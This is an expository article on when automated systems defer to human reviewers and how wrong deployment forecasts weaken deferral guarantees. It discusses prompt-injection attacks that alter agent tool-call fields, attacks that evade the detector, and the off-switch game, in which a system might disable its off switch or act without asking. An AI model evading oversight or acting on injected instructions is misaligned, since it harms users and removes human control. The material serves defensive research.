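# Deciding when to defer to humans under a misspecified forecast of deployment conditions

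## Deferral rules and the forecasts behind them

An automated system defers when it hands a case, or the final say on a proposed action, to a human. For example, software that reads chest X-rays can report a finding itself or pass the image to a radiologist, and an agent that operates a phone can press the payment button or stop and ask the owner. Research on this choice began in the 1950s with pattern recognition machines and now includes AI agents that take long sequences of actions.

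Every system that defers some cases to humans needs a rule for choosing which ones. Designers usually tune this rule on a forecast, the probability distribution over cases and outcomes that they expect in deployment. The forecast may be explicit, as in a table of frequencies, or implicit in a sample of past cases. If the actual distribution in deployment differs, the forecast is misspecified, and the rule may let through more failures than the designers intended.

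The unreviewed failure rate is the share of all cases in which the system acts alone and fails. Mistakes by the human reviewer do not count towards it. The risk budget is the highest unreviewed failure rate the rule may allow.

Take a system that gives each case a risk score of low, middle or high, and suppose its risk budget is 1.5 percent of all cases. Its designers forecast the following:

| Risk score | Share of cases | Failure rate when the system acts alone | Failures as a share of all cases |
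|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Middle | 15% | 4% | 0.6% |
| High | 5% | 30% | 1.5% |

Acting on every case would give an unreviewed failure rate of 2.5 percent, well over budget. Acting on only the low and middle cases gives 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 percent, and humans review the remaining 5 percent.

### Chow's rule

The oldest deferral rule compares two costs. Let r(x) be the probability that the system fails if it acts alone on case x, F the cost of a failure, and c the cost of a human review. Write p(x) for the share of cases of type x, and let a(x) be 1 if the system acts on x and 0 if it defers. The expected cost per case is then

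Σ p(x) · [ a(x) · r(x) · F + (1 − a(x)) · c ].

The designer can set a(x) separately for each type of case, so minimizing each bracket minimizes the whole sum. The bracket equals r(x) · F if the system acts and c if it defers. The system should therefore act when r(x) < c/F and defer when r(x) > c/F. When r(x) = c/F, both choices give the same value.

This is Chow's rule, named after the engineer C. K. Chow. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the optimal rule and the general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), Chow had already derived the best classifier in 1957, both for a fixed penalty per rejection and for a cap on the rejection rate.

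If a failure in the three-level example costs 1,000 and a review costs 100, the threshold is 10 percent. The expected cost of acting is 5 on a low case, 40 on a middle case and 300 on a high one, so the system acts on the first two levels and defers on the third. Any ratio of review cost to failure cost between 4 and 30 percent gives the same rule.

The comparison does not depend on the shares p(x). If the failure probability for each kind of case and the losses assigned to failures and reviews are still correct in deployment, Chow's rule still minimizes expected loss, however often each kind of case occurs. But the rule does not limit the number of failures. Many designers want such a limit, often because they cannot measure the losses from a failure and a review in the same units.

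Suppose a risk budget caps the total risk the system may take, and the designer wants it to handle as many cases as possible within that cap. Each case on which the system acts uses up r(x) of the budget, so it should take the safest cases first and stop when the budget runs out. The result is again a threshold on r(x), but its position now depends on the share of cases at each level of risk. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves a closely related result for three formulations: a fixed cost of rejection, a target error rate among accepted cases, and a target share of accepted cases. All three lead to a threshold on the conditional risk. With a fixed cost, the threshold equals that cost, whereas setting it in the other two requires the distribution of cases.

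Their optimal rule may also choose at random which cases exactly on the threshold to act on. In the example, low and middle cases leave 0.5 points of the budget unused, and acting on all high cases would need 1.5. A system that acted on a random third of them would use the budget exactly and cut the reviewed share from 5 to 3.3 percent. Few designers would want to explain such a lottery to the people who lose it, so the example keeps to the plain rule and leaves the 0.5 points unused.

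### Learning to defer

Chow's rule gives every review the same cost, but a real reviewer makes more mistakes on some cases than on others. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing learning to defer in 2018. In this approach, either the model or a human expert decides each case, and the training data determine which.

Most later work builds on the version in Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), which assigns the combined system a loss of one whenever the model or expert making the decision is wrong. By the same case-by-case argument as before, the optimal rule is to defer when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. If a constant penalty for deferring replaces the loss from the expert's errors, the problem reduces to Chow's. To learn the rule from data, Mozannar and Sontag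 treated deferral as an extra class alongside the ordinary labels and trained a single network on a loss whose minimum coincides with the optimal rule.

Training a model jointly with its deferral rule has an advantage over adding the rule to a finished model. Mozannar and Sontag gave an example with two groups of inputs, where the expert classifies the larger group perfectly. A simple model trained alone on both groups may fit neither, while one trained with its deferral rule can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller. Later work refined the training losses, and Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended the theoretical guarantees to several experts and to the common case where the model already exists and only the deferral rule must be learned.

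These guarantees concern the average error of the human and the machine together, and none limits the unreviewed failure rate. Mozannar and Sontag assumed training cases drawn independently from one distribution, with samples of the expert's decisions on them. The guarantees therefore also depend on a forecast that deployment will bring the same mix of cases and the same expert, performing as before.

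The second condition is easy to overlook. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) criticises all existing methods for treating human performance as static. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 82.74 percent in the early morning to 71.70 percent in the late morning. A drop of that size can change whether the system should defer. If a reviewer fails on 20 percent of high-risk cases when fresh and 35 percent when tired, a system that fails on 30 percent should defer to the fresh reviewer but act on its own when the reviewer is tired. Mou and colleagues therefore fed the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers into the deferral rule, which beat the standard method on three tasks with simulated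 experts. In deployment that record has gaps, because the system observes the expert only on the cases it defers.

### Thresholds from held-out cases

Selective prediction leaves the expert out of the calculation. It measures coverage, the share of cases the model keeps, and selective risk, the error rate among those cases. In the three-level example, coverage is 95 percent and selective risk is 1.0/0.95, or about 1.05 percent. The unreviewed failure rate is selective risk multiplied by coverage, so any ceiling on selective risk also holds for the unreviewed failure rate, but not the reverse.

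Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to choose a confidence threshold that meets a target error rate with high probability. Their procedure tries a series of thresholds on a labelled sample. At each one, it counts the errors among the accepted cases and calculates the largest true error rate that could plausibly have produced so few. It searches for the threshold that accepts the most cases while keeping this upper estimate below the target. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, they set a 1 percent target and allowed a 0.1 percent chance of missing it. The resulting classifier accepted 78.6 percent of new test images and misclassified 0.92 percent of those. The proof requires that the labelled sample and the later cases be drawn independently from the same distribution.

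Conformal prediction uses held-out cases to set a threshold on a model's scores, so that the set of answers above the threshold contains the right one with a chosen probability. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) applied it to robotics in *Robots That Ask For Help*, an early use of the method for deferral. A language model proposed several next steps for a robot and scored each one. The robot acted if exactly one option cleared the threshold and asked a human if more than one did. With 400 calibration examples, the method met its target success rates with 10 to 24 percent less human help than the baselines needed. With a language model whose scores were badly skewed, the method still met the target, but the rate of asking rose from 67 to 86 percent. The guarantee assumes that new scenarios come from the same distribution as the calibration examples and that the human gives the right answer.

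Conformal risk control carries the idea over from sets of answers to losses of other kinds, and it fits a risk budget directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, gave the general method. For deferral it works as follows. Take n held-out cases with known outcomes. For each threshold τ on the estimated risk, count the cases k(τ) on which the system would have acted and failed. Then choose the largest τ for which

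(k(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the risk budget. The added 1 in the numerator charges the next, unseen case as though it were certain to fail.

The proof uses a hypothetical threshold, the loosest one at which failures make up no more than α of a pool containing the new case and the n held-out ones. This threshold depends on which cases are in the pool, not on their order. If every order is equally probable, a condition known as exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any member of the pool, so the probability that the system acts on it and fails at this threshold is at most α. The real threshold is at least as strict, because it is set by counting the new case as a failure. A stricter threshold never adds unreviewed failures, so the same bound holds for the real one.

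Suppose the designers of the three-level system hold out 1,000 cases that match the forecast exactly. Acting on low and middle cases would have produced 10 failures, which gives 11/1,001, or about 1.1 percent, within the 1.5 percent budget. If the system had acted on all cases, there would have been 25 failures, and 26/1,001 is about 2.6 percent. The method therefore selects the rule that acts on low and middle cases. With fewer than 66 held-out cases, it would defer everything, because 1/(n + 1) exceeds 1.5 percent even with no failures.

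*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) lists the assumptions: the held-out cases and the new case must be exchangeable, the loss must have an upper limit, the loss must never increase with more caution, and the prediction model must stay fixed. Only exchangeability concerns deployment, and it is a strong assumption because it covers the shares of low, middle and high cases as well as the failure rate within each level. The method needs no written forecast because the held-out sample serves as one.

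More caution never increases the loss if the loss counts only unreviewed failures. This condition no longer holds once the loss also counts the reviewer's mistakes, because deferring a case that the system would have got right can then increase the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that without the condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. Their remedy assigns each case the largest loss it would have at any more cautious setting, but this helps only when the condition nearly holds. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) addresses losses that violate the condition directly.

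The guarantee is also an average. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the expectation runs over the draw of the held-out cases as well as over the new one. In the example, even with a correct forecast and 1,000 random held-out cases, the method would act on every case in about 1 percent of draws, because the sample happened to contain 14 or fewer failures instead of the expected 25. The system's failure rate would then be 2.5 percent until someone recalibrated it. In about 8 percent of draws, the method would be too cautious and defer the middle cases too. The rate averaged over all draws stays under 1.5 percent, but a hospital that calibrates once depends on a single draw. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure, and the adjusted version that Ren and colleagues used, directly limit the probability of an unlucky sample.

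### Two systems from 2026

*CRC-Router* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to chest X-rays. Five image classifiers each estimate the probability of 14 findings, such as a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart. For each finding, a small network estimates the probability of error from the classifiers' average estimate and four measures of uncertainty, including how much the classifiers disagree and how unusual the image looks. Conformal risk control then sets a separate threshold for each finding. If the estimated probability of error is above the threshold, the finding goes to a stronger model or a human. Otherwise, the system's reading stands.

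The target was an unreviewed failure rate of 5 percent for each finding. On a public collection of 112,120 X-rays, the router accepted 91.3 percent of readings with an average failure rate of 3.9 percent, compared with 9.2 percent when the system accepted every reading. Thirteen of the 14 findings met the target, and pneumothorax (collapsed lung) missed it at 5.9 percent. This deviation, which Li and colleagues call modest, is larger than chance would ordinarily produce with about 14,000 independent images for calibration and 28,000 for testing. However, some images are of the same patient and so are not independent, which may explain part of the deviation.

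A budget per finding is also looser than a budget per patient, because fourteen findings at an average of 3.9 percent add up to roughly 0.55 accepted errors per X-ray.

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable safeguard for agents that operate a phone. The agent proposes a tap, a swipe or some typing, and a model called the Guardian scores that action's risk, given the screen and the user's original goal. The phone carries out actions that score below a conformal threshold. A second model, the Diagnostician, examines the rest and decides whether to make the agent reconsider, abort, or ask the user, which is the only one of the three options that defers to a human.

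On 1,075 held-out steps with a 5 percent target, the system carried out 89.95 percent of the proposed actions, and the harmful actions it carried out made up 2.42 percent of all steps. Feng and colleagues describe the budget as a limit on the share of autonomous actions that are harmful, but their bound has all proposed steps in the denominator. On the 150 harmful tasks of their benchmark, Phone-Harm, the harmful actions carried out made up 4.37 percent of all steps but more than 5 percent of the steps carried out. The guarantee does not strictly apply to that test, because people wrote the tasks independently of the calibration data.

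Another of their experiments, which compared versions of the Diagnostician at the same conformal threshold, exposes a gap in the design. The full system carried out 93.30 percent of actions, and its harm rate was 5.67 percent, above the target. This is probably because the Diagnostician released some of the actions that the threshold had stopped. A bound on the actions that pass the threshold does not cover actions that a later component releases.

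### From one forecast to a set of them

All these rules rely on a single distribution, either written down by a designer or represented by a held-out sample. An ambiguity set replaces that distribution with a collection of them, and the decision must be acceptable under every member. The designers of the three-level system might trust their failure rates but doubt their shares, unable to rule out that middle cases make up 25 percent of the total and low cases only 70. Acting on low and middle cases would then give an unreviewed failure rate of 1.35 percent, so the rule stays within budget under both forecasts. A larger set protects against more forecast errors but eventually makes the system defer more. The set is often a ball, which contains every distribution within a certain distance, the radius, of the original forecast. Distributionally robust optimization chooses the decision with the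 best worst-case expected result over such a set. The protection depends on which distributions the designer includes. Γ-minimax uses a chosen set of priors, f-divergence balls contain reweighted versions of the forecast, and Wasserstein balls contain versions in which the cases themselves have moved.

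## How a wrong forecast weakens the guarantee

A forecast for deferral combines several estimates, and each can be wrong while the others are right. It gives the share p(x) of each kind of case and the probability r(x) that the system fails on it. If the rule takes the human reviewer into account, the forecast also gives the probability h(x) that the reviewer fails. It also has a support, the set of cases to which it assigns nonzero probability.

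| Error in the forecast | Chow's rule | Rules with a risk budget, including conformal ones | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of cases | Still optimal | Can exceed the budget | Still optimal if right for each case |
| Failure rate for a given case | Can choose wrongly | Can exceed the budget | Can choose wrongly |
| Reliability of the human | No effect, unless the review cost includes human mistakes | Unreviewed failures stay the same, reviewed ones may rise | Can choose wrongly |
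| Support | No sound estimate to compare with the threshold | No guarantee | No training data for the choice |

### Wrong shares

Suppose the failure rates of the three-level system are correct, but low, middle and high cases make up 50, 40 and 10 percent of deployment instead of 80, 15 and 5. The system still acts on low and middle cases, so its unreviewed failure rate is

0.50 · 0.5% + 0.40 · 4% = 0.25% + 1.6% = 1.85%.

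This is up from 1.0 percent and breaks the 1.5 percent budget.

Chow's rule leads to the same decisions under both sets of shares. With a failure cost of 1,000 and a review cost of 100, the expected cost per case rises from 15 to 28.5, but every alternative would cost more. Deferring the middle cases as well would cost 52.5 per case, and acting on everything would cost 48.5.

A rule tuned to a risk budget has no such protection. To get back within budget, the system has to defer middle-level cases too. The unreviewed failure rate then falls to 0.25 percent, but half of all cases go to humans, ten times the 5 percent the designers planned for. Much of that burden comes from having only three levels. A system that acted on a random 78 percent of middle-level cases would meet the budget exactly and defer under 19 percent of all cases. A finer risk score could achieve something similar without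 randomizing.

Calibration on held-out cases does not help if those cases resemble the forecast rather than deployment. Conformal risk control calibrated on the 1,000 cases in the earlier example would still allow action on low and middle cases, and the failure rate in deployment would still be 1.85 percent. The theorem remains true, but it does not apply here because the calibration and deployment cases are not exchangeable.

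Rules tuned to reviewer capacity fail in another way, because reviewers can't handle the extra high-risk cases. Suppose the hospital has staff to review 5 percent of cases, the forecast share of high-risk ones, but in deployment 10 percent are high-risk. If the system acts on the half that nobody has time to review, and 30 percent of those cases fail, it adds 5% · 30% = 1.5 points of failures. The total reaches 3.35 percent, more than double the budget. If those cases wait instead, the queue grows every day.

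Even Chow's rule tolerates only some errors in the forecast shares. In practice, a system compares a score with the threshold, and cases with the same score can have different failure rates. If the forecast gets the mix of those cases wrong, it can also get the average failure rate for that score wrong. Suppose the system fails on 2 percent of one kind of middle case and 12 percent of another, and the forecast mix is four of the first kind to one of the second. The average failure rate is then 4 percent. If the harder kind grows to nine tenths of middle cases, the average rises to 11 percent, which is above the 10 percent threshold. The system should then defer all middle cases, even though its failure rate on each kind is unchanged.

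Estimates for rare cases are also the least certain. The 1,000 held-out cases include only about 50 high-risk ones, so their 30 percent failure rate has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. This uncertainty matters more if high-risk cases become common.

### Separate budgets for separate groups

Giving each group of cases its own budget can remove the dependence on shares. If the three-level system had to keep the failure rate within every level below 1.5 percent, it would act only on low cases. Its unreviewed failure rate could then not exceed 0.5 percent, whatever the shares. Under the original forecast, however, it would defer 20 percent of cases instead of 5 percent.

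*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the tool calls of AI agents. A tool call is a structured command with named fields, such as the recipient and body of an email. Hidden instructions in a web page or an incoming message can change those fields against the user's wishes. A changed recipient or bank account is usually more dangerous than a changed phrase in the body, so the method sorts fields by role and uses conformal risk control to set a threshold for each role. A detector scores how strongly untrusted text has influenced a field's value. If the score exceeds the threshold for the field's role, the controller restores a trusted value, blocks the call or escalates it.

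The paper argues against a single average budget because it can allow a much higher violation rate within one role. If a role accounts for a share p of all fields and the average violation rate is at most α, the rate within that role can be as high as α/p. Fields that name a recipient or account, which the paper calls targets, made up about 12 percent of the total, so an average budget of 1 percent can allow a violation rate of about 8 percent among them. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents, a controller with a 10 percent average budget had an overall violation rate of 2.9 percent but let through every attacked target field.

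Rahman and colleagues then froze the thresholds and tested them under eight changes of model or attack, with a 2 percent budget for target fields. The conformal thresholds set for each role met the budget in every test and let through no violations. A single conformal threshold met it in 57.5 percent of tests on average. Fixed thresholds for each role, set without the conformal correction, did as well as the conformal ones, so separating the thresholds by role accounts for the robustness in this test. But the method also blocked or changed 30.6 percent of harmless values. When the controller rejected every flagged call, the agents completed 9.9 percent of their tasks, compared with 35.1 percent without any defence.

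Dividing cases into groups also leaves the mix within each group uncontrolled. About 91 percent of the target fields in these tests were under attack. If attackers touched only 1 percent of them in deployment, a 2 percent budget would hold even if every attack succeeded. Calibrating only on attacked fields avoids this problem by limiting the success rate of attacks, however common they are. Credentials such as passwords were too rare to calibrate separately. The calibration samples held between 0 and 22 such fields, too few to support a 1 percent budget, so the method pools them with other dangerous roles. The guarantee for the pool again depends on the mix inside it.

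### The total variation bound

When the shares and the failure rates may both be wrong, a general bound limits the damage. Let z stand for a case together with its outcome, P(z) for its probability in the forecast, Q(z) for its probability in deployment, and L(z) for a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for an unreviewed failure and 0 otherwise. The total variation distance is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |Q(z) − P(z)|.

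Both distributions sum to one, so the probability that Q adds in some places equals the probability that it removes in others. The distance is the amount on either side. The change in expected loss is

Σ Q(z) · L(z) − Σ P(z) · L(z) = Σ (Q(z) − P(z)) · L(z).

Terms where Q(z) is smaller than P(z) are zero or negative, so dropping them cannot decrease the sum. In the remaining terms L(z) is at most 1, so replacing it with 1 cannot decrease the sum either. The sum is then the total probability that Q adds, which is TV(P, Q). Expected loss in deployment is therefore at most the forecast loss plus the total variation distance. Rahman and colleagues apply this bound to each role separately. It also covers thresholds chosen from a held-out sample, because it holds for every threshold and hence on average over the sample.

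In the three-level example, the distance is ½ · (30 + 25 + 5) = 30 points. The bound therefore allows an unreviewed failure rate of 31 percent, while the actual rate is 1.85 percent. The rate would reach the bound only if the shift moved 30 percent of cases from certain success to certain failure. Here, most of the probability moves from cases that fail 0.5 percent of the time to cases that fail 4 percent of the time, and the rest goes to high cases, which humans review.

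If the designers trust the failure rates and doubt only the shares, they can replace the maximum loss of 1 with the range of average losses across levels. Under the rule that defers high cases, average losses run from 0 for high cases to 4 percent for middle cases, so the failure rate can rise by at most 0.04 · 30 = 1.2 points, to 2.2 percent. This bound is much closer to the true rate. With 0.5 points of the budget unused, the general bound guarantees compliance only for shifts of up to 0.5 percentage points, while the sharper bound guarantees it for shifts of up to 12.5 points.

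Total variation also counts differences that don't affect failure. If a hospital's new scanner prints a different logo on every X-ray, the old and new images have no overlap, so the distance is 1, its maximum, even if the failure rate stays the same.

The most direct measurements come from work on training language models. Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *C-GRPO*, used conformal thresholds to decide how many answers a model should sample for each training question. They calibrated the thresholds on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, so that a set of candidate answers would contain the right one 88 percent of the time. They then tested them on other collections:

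| Test questions | Estimated distance | Lower bound on coverage | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0 | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.06 | 81.5% | 83.6% |
| MATH-500 | 0.15 | 72.5% | 76.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.29 | 58.5% | 70.4% |

The share of questions whose right answer was missing from the set rose from 12.1 to 29.6 percent, so Fayyazi and colleagues are generous in taking the margins over the bound as a sign of robustness. The loss of coverage relative to the GSM8K result was between 60 and 74 percent of the estimated distance, so the bound was much tighter than in the three-level example.

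The estimated distances, however, are almost certainly too small, because they are computed from summary features: how often the model solves the questions, how much its responses vary in length, and how much the wording overlaps with the calibration questions. Summarizing cases can reduce the total variation distance but never increase it. A reader could nearly always tell a school mathematics problem from a graduate science question, so the distance between the full distributions must be close to 1, and the bound would then guarantee nothing. The figures in the table are valid bounds only if the chance of missing the right answer depends on the summary features alone.

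Rahman and colleagues found a much weaker relation for tool calls. They added noise to their detector in nine stages and compared the violation rate with the measured distance for target fields. For the fixed role thresholds, the correlation was only 0.10. These thresholds exceeded the 2 percent budget once the distance reached about 0.41, where the bound allows a violation rate of up to 43 percent. But the paper also reports a violation rate of 0.5 to 1.0 percent for these thresholds at every stage, so they may have exceeded the budget in individual runs rather than on average.

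### Wrong failure rates and unforeseen cases

The sharper version of the bound does not help when the failure rates are wrong. If the three-level system fails on 12 percent of middle cases rather than 4 percent, its unreviewed failure rate is 2.2 percent even if the shares of cases match the forecast. Chow's rule also makes the wrong choice, because it lets the system act on middle cases even though their 12 percent failure rate is above the rule's threshold.

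An attacker can cause such an error deliberately. In another test by Rahman and colleagues, the attacker's value no longer appeared word for word in the text the agent read. The detector's score for separating violated from intact fields, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.76 to 0.39. A single threshold set on the earlier attacks then let through 4.8 percent of violations on average and 60 percent in the worst case. The total variation bound is loose for accidental shifts, but it may be less loose under attack, because an attacker looks for the cases in which the system acts and fails.

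Researchers do not always separate these errors in the same way. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) describes the move from photographs of cats to paintings of cats as covariate shift, because the inputs change while the set of labels stays the same. The stricter definition also requires the outcome probabilities for each input to stay the same. That requirement is little help to a designer whose data contain no paintings, because a forecast built from photographs gives paintings a probability of zero and contains no failure rate for them. The system has to extrapolate, usually from the classifier's confidence. Heng and Soh prove that deferring the least confident predictions is optimal if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 90 percent confidence are right 90 percent of the time. Modern neural networks are often poorly calibrated even on familiar data.

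A held-out sample gives some protection even against kinds of case it misses. If a kind of case is absent from 1,000 random cases, its share is below about 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. Even if the system acted and failed on every such case, the failure rate would rise by at most 0.3 percentage points. This holds only if deployment has the same distribution as the sample, so it does not cover a kind of case that appears only after a new scanner or software update.

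Learned deferral rules can behave erratically on such cases. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) tested them on retinal photographs from the AIROGS collection, corrupted with five levels of noise and five levels of blur. For a model trained jointly with its deferral rule, lowering the penalty for deferral sometimes reduced the number of referrals, the opposite of what an operator trying to be more careful would want. A rule trained separately from the model did not show this reversal, but its performance fell as the noise increased.

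The results for tool calls were better. When Rahman and colleagues tested their thresholds on tools absent from calibration, the conformal role thresholds stayed within the 2 percent budget in all 24 combinations of model and tool set, and the fixed role thresholds did so in 19. The conformal thresholds also stopped more harmless values (42.2 percent, against 33.0 percent for the fixed ones), and this strictness probably explains much of their advantage.

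### Wrong beliefs about the reviewer

Many systems pass difficult cases to a larger model before, or instead of, a human. In such a cascade, the usual rule is to defer when the smaller model's confidence falls below a threshold. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, compared this practice with the optimal rule, which defers when

P(larger model is right) − P(smaller model is right) > cost of deferring.

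The smaller model's confidence is enough to decide when to defer if it ranks cases for deferral in the same order as the gain in accuracy from using the larger model. This holds when the larger model is equally reliable on every case, but otherwise the two rankings can differ. Suppose the smaller model is right on 60 percent of blurred images and 60 percent of images of rare objects, with matching confidence, while the larger one is right on 60 and 80 percent. If deferring is worthwhile only when it raises accuracy by more than 10 points, the system should defer only on the rare objects, but a confidence threshold treats both groups alike.

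Jitkrittum and colleagues identified three conditions under which confidence-based cascades do badly. In the first, the larger model was a specialist, trained on images of dogs and only a few other images, and the smaller model wasted deferrals by sending it images of other things. In the second, the training labels for some classes were random, so neither model could do well on those classes and deferring gained nothing. The third was distribution shift. Both models were trained on 100 classes of images, of which 50 or 75 were rare, with 50 examples each instead of 500, and then tested on all classes equally. The larger model did better on the rare classes, so the benefit of deferring varied from class to class.

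A small additional network, trained to predict when the larger model would be right and the smaller one wrong, made better choices under all three conditions. It helped little or not at all without a shift. It also overfitted its training data in one version of the dog experiment, so a learned estimate used in place of confidence is another forecast that can be wrong.

The optimal rule applies to a human reviewer too, whose reliability may also change over time. For their experiments on drifting experts, Mou and colleagues took accuracy curves from people who had each labelled 200 small images. Of 2,571 annotators, 18 became more than 10 points less accurate between the first and second half of the session. The experiments used three of these curves to simulate experts, one of whom stayed nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply.

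Standard learning to defer, which assumes that an expert's reliability is constant, reached accuracies of 90.4, 91.5 and 93.9 percent with the three simulated experts. A recurrent network that tracked the position in the session and the expert's observed results reached 93.7, 93.7 and 94.8 percent. When Mou and colleagues replayed the annotators' real answers, the network's gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last was too small to distinguish from chance.

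Most of this improvement came from learning when the expert's reliability usually declines. Withholding all feedback about the expert's recent answers reduced the improvement by at most 0.36 points. The method therefore replaces a forecast of constant reliability with a forecast of how reliability changes over a session. Feedback mattered more when an expert departed from the learned pattern, but its contribution was still modest, reaching 0.58 points for one annotator during an unexpected 15-point drop in accuracy.

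The chest X-ray experiment suggests that drift often matters less than these figures imply. Mou and colleagues used a study of 117,402 trainee reports to model how a radiologist's accuracy changes over the working week, then scaled the changes to the accuracy range of three real radiologists, 69.5 to 88.5 percent. This drift was too small to change the deferral decision over the week, so they amplified it until accuracy ranged from 50 to 100 percent. With the amplified drift, the probability that the system ranked an image with a finding above one without it rose from 0.792 to 0.836. A change in human reliability affects the optimal choice only when human reliability crosses the machine's, and a tired radiologist may still be better than the system on the cases it defers.

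A change of reviewer can be more abrupt than fatigue. Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Defer to a Population*, point out that existing systems fit their deferral rule to particular people, so a replacement doctor from a neighbouring hospital may receive the wrong cases. Their method adjusts the rule using a small set of the new expert's past decisions. It assumes the new expert comes from the same population as the experts in the training data.

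The deferral rule can change how well people perform. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) found in a user study that when most of the cases sent to participants belonged to one class, they were less accurate on that class. Exploratory analysis suggested that after a long run of identical answers, people became more likely to switch to a wrong one. An error in the forecast shares can therefore make the estimate of human reliability wrong, even if the reviewers are the same people and are no more tired. In the three-level example, when reviewers see only high-risk cases, the system would have failed on 30 percent of them. When the system also defers middle cases to stay within budget, that figure falls to 9.2 percent of the cases reviewed, and the designers' estimate of how reliably people catch those failures comes from a different queue.

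## The off-switch game when the system misjudges the human or the stakes

In the rules described so far, designers choose a threshold and the system obeys it. A capable system might be able to evade such a rule, for example by disabling its own off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models when a system that maximizes expected utility would defer without being forced to.

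The system is considering an action whose utility to a human is U. The human knows U, but the system has only a forecast of it. The system can act, which gives U, or switch itself off, which gives 0. It can also defer by proposing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or switch the system off. A rational human allows the action exactly when U is at least 0, so deferring gives max(U, 0).

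Let G be the expected gain, E[max(U, 0)], and L the expected loss, E[max(−U, 0)]. Under the system's forecast, acting is worth G − L, switching off is worth 0, and deferring is worth G. Since neither G nor L can be negative, deferring is never worse than the alternatives. If the forecast gives some probability to both positive and negative values of U, deferring is strictly better, because the human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The theorem is closely related to Good's theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision.

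This result holds even if the forecast of U is badly wrong, as long as the forecast allows for both positive and negative values. But the system must also expect the human to make no mistakes, and asking the human must have no downside. If either condition fails, the forecast of U matters a great deal.

### A hotel booking under two forecasts

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, uses an example from Stuart Russell. Alice's AI assistant can book her an expensive hotel or ask her first. It forecasts that the booking's utility to her is uniformly distributed between −40 and 60, so booking without asking has an expected utility of 10. If the assistant asks, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and the bookings she approves have an average utility of 30, so asking has an expected utility of 0.6 · 30 = 18.

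If the forecast is instead uniform between −10 and 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 · 45 = 40.5. The assistant still asks, but the advantage of asking has shrunk from 8 to 0.5.

Neth then supposes that Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε. The assistant may mishear her, or she may be lying or deceiving herself about what she wants. Under the second forecast, asking is worth

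0.9 · (1 − ε) · 45 + 0.1 · ε · (−5) = 40.5 − 41ε.

This falls below 40 when ε exceeds 0.5/41, or about 1.2 percent. In general, asking is worth (1 − ε)G − εL, which beats acting when

ε < L / (G + L).

| Range of utility | Book without asking | Ask, no human errors | Ask, 5% errors | Error rate above which booking is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 16.7 | 30.8% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 38.45 | 1.2% |

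Suppose the true range is −40 to 60 and Alice's true error rate is 5 percent. Asking is then worth 0.6 · 0.95 · 30 − 0.4 · 0.05 · 20 = 17.1 − 0.4 = 16.7. An assistant with the correct error rate but the optimistic forecast calculates 38.45 for asking and 40 for booking, so it books. Booking is actually worth 10, which is 6.7 less than asking. The forecast implies that Alice will dislike 10 percent of such bookings, but she dislikes 40 percent, and she reviews none of them beforehand. If the assistant had asked, she would have mistakenly approved a booking she dislikes in only 2 percent of cases.

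Misjudging Alice's reliability can do the same damage, but the misjudgement has to be much larger. With the correct range, the assistant would book without asking only if it estimated her error rate at more than 31 percent.

Neth's threshold assumes that Alice errs equally often whether the stakes are large or small. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead considered a human who errs mostly when little is at stake, allowing the action with probability

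π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where a larger β means noisier decisions. With β = 10, this human would allow an action worth −5 about 38 percent of the time, but one worth −40 less than 2 percent of the time. If Alice's mistakes followed this pattern, an assistant with the optimistic forecast would keep asking until her overall error rate reached about 8 percent, rather than 1.2. At an error rate of 5 percent, the choice therefore depends on which pattern of mistakes the assistant expects.

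For a normally distributed forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the advantage of deferring over the best alternative is

σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction).

Here π′(U) is the rate at which the human's willingness to allow the action rises with its utility, and a correction is a human decision that overrides the system's best guess. The second term is the utility that would be lost if corrections were random. The first is the benefit that comes from corrections being related to U, and it disappears as σ approaches zero. A system that is too sure of its forecast is therefore hard to correct, but designers cannot simply add uncertainty until it defers, because a system that is less sure than it should be is ineffective. The paper left the effects of a misspecified model to later work.

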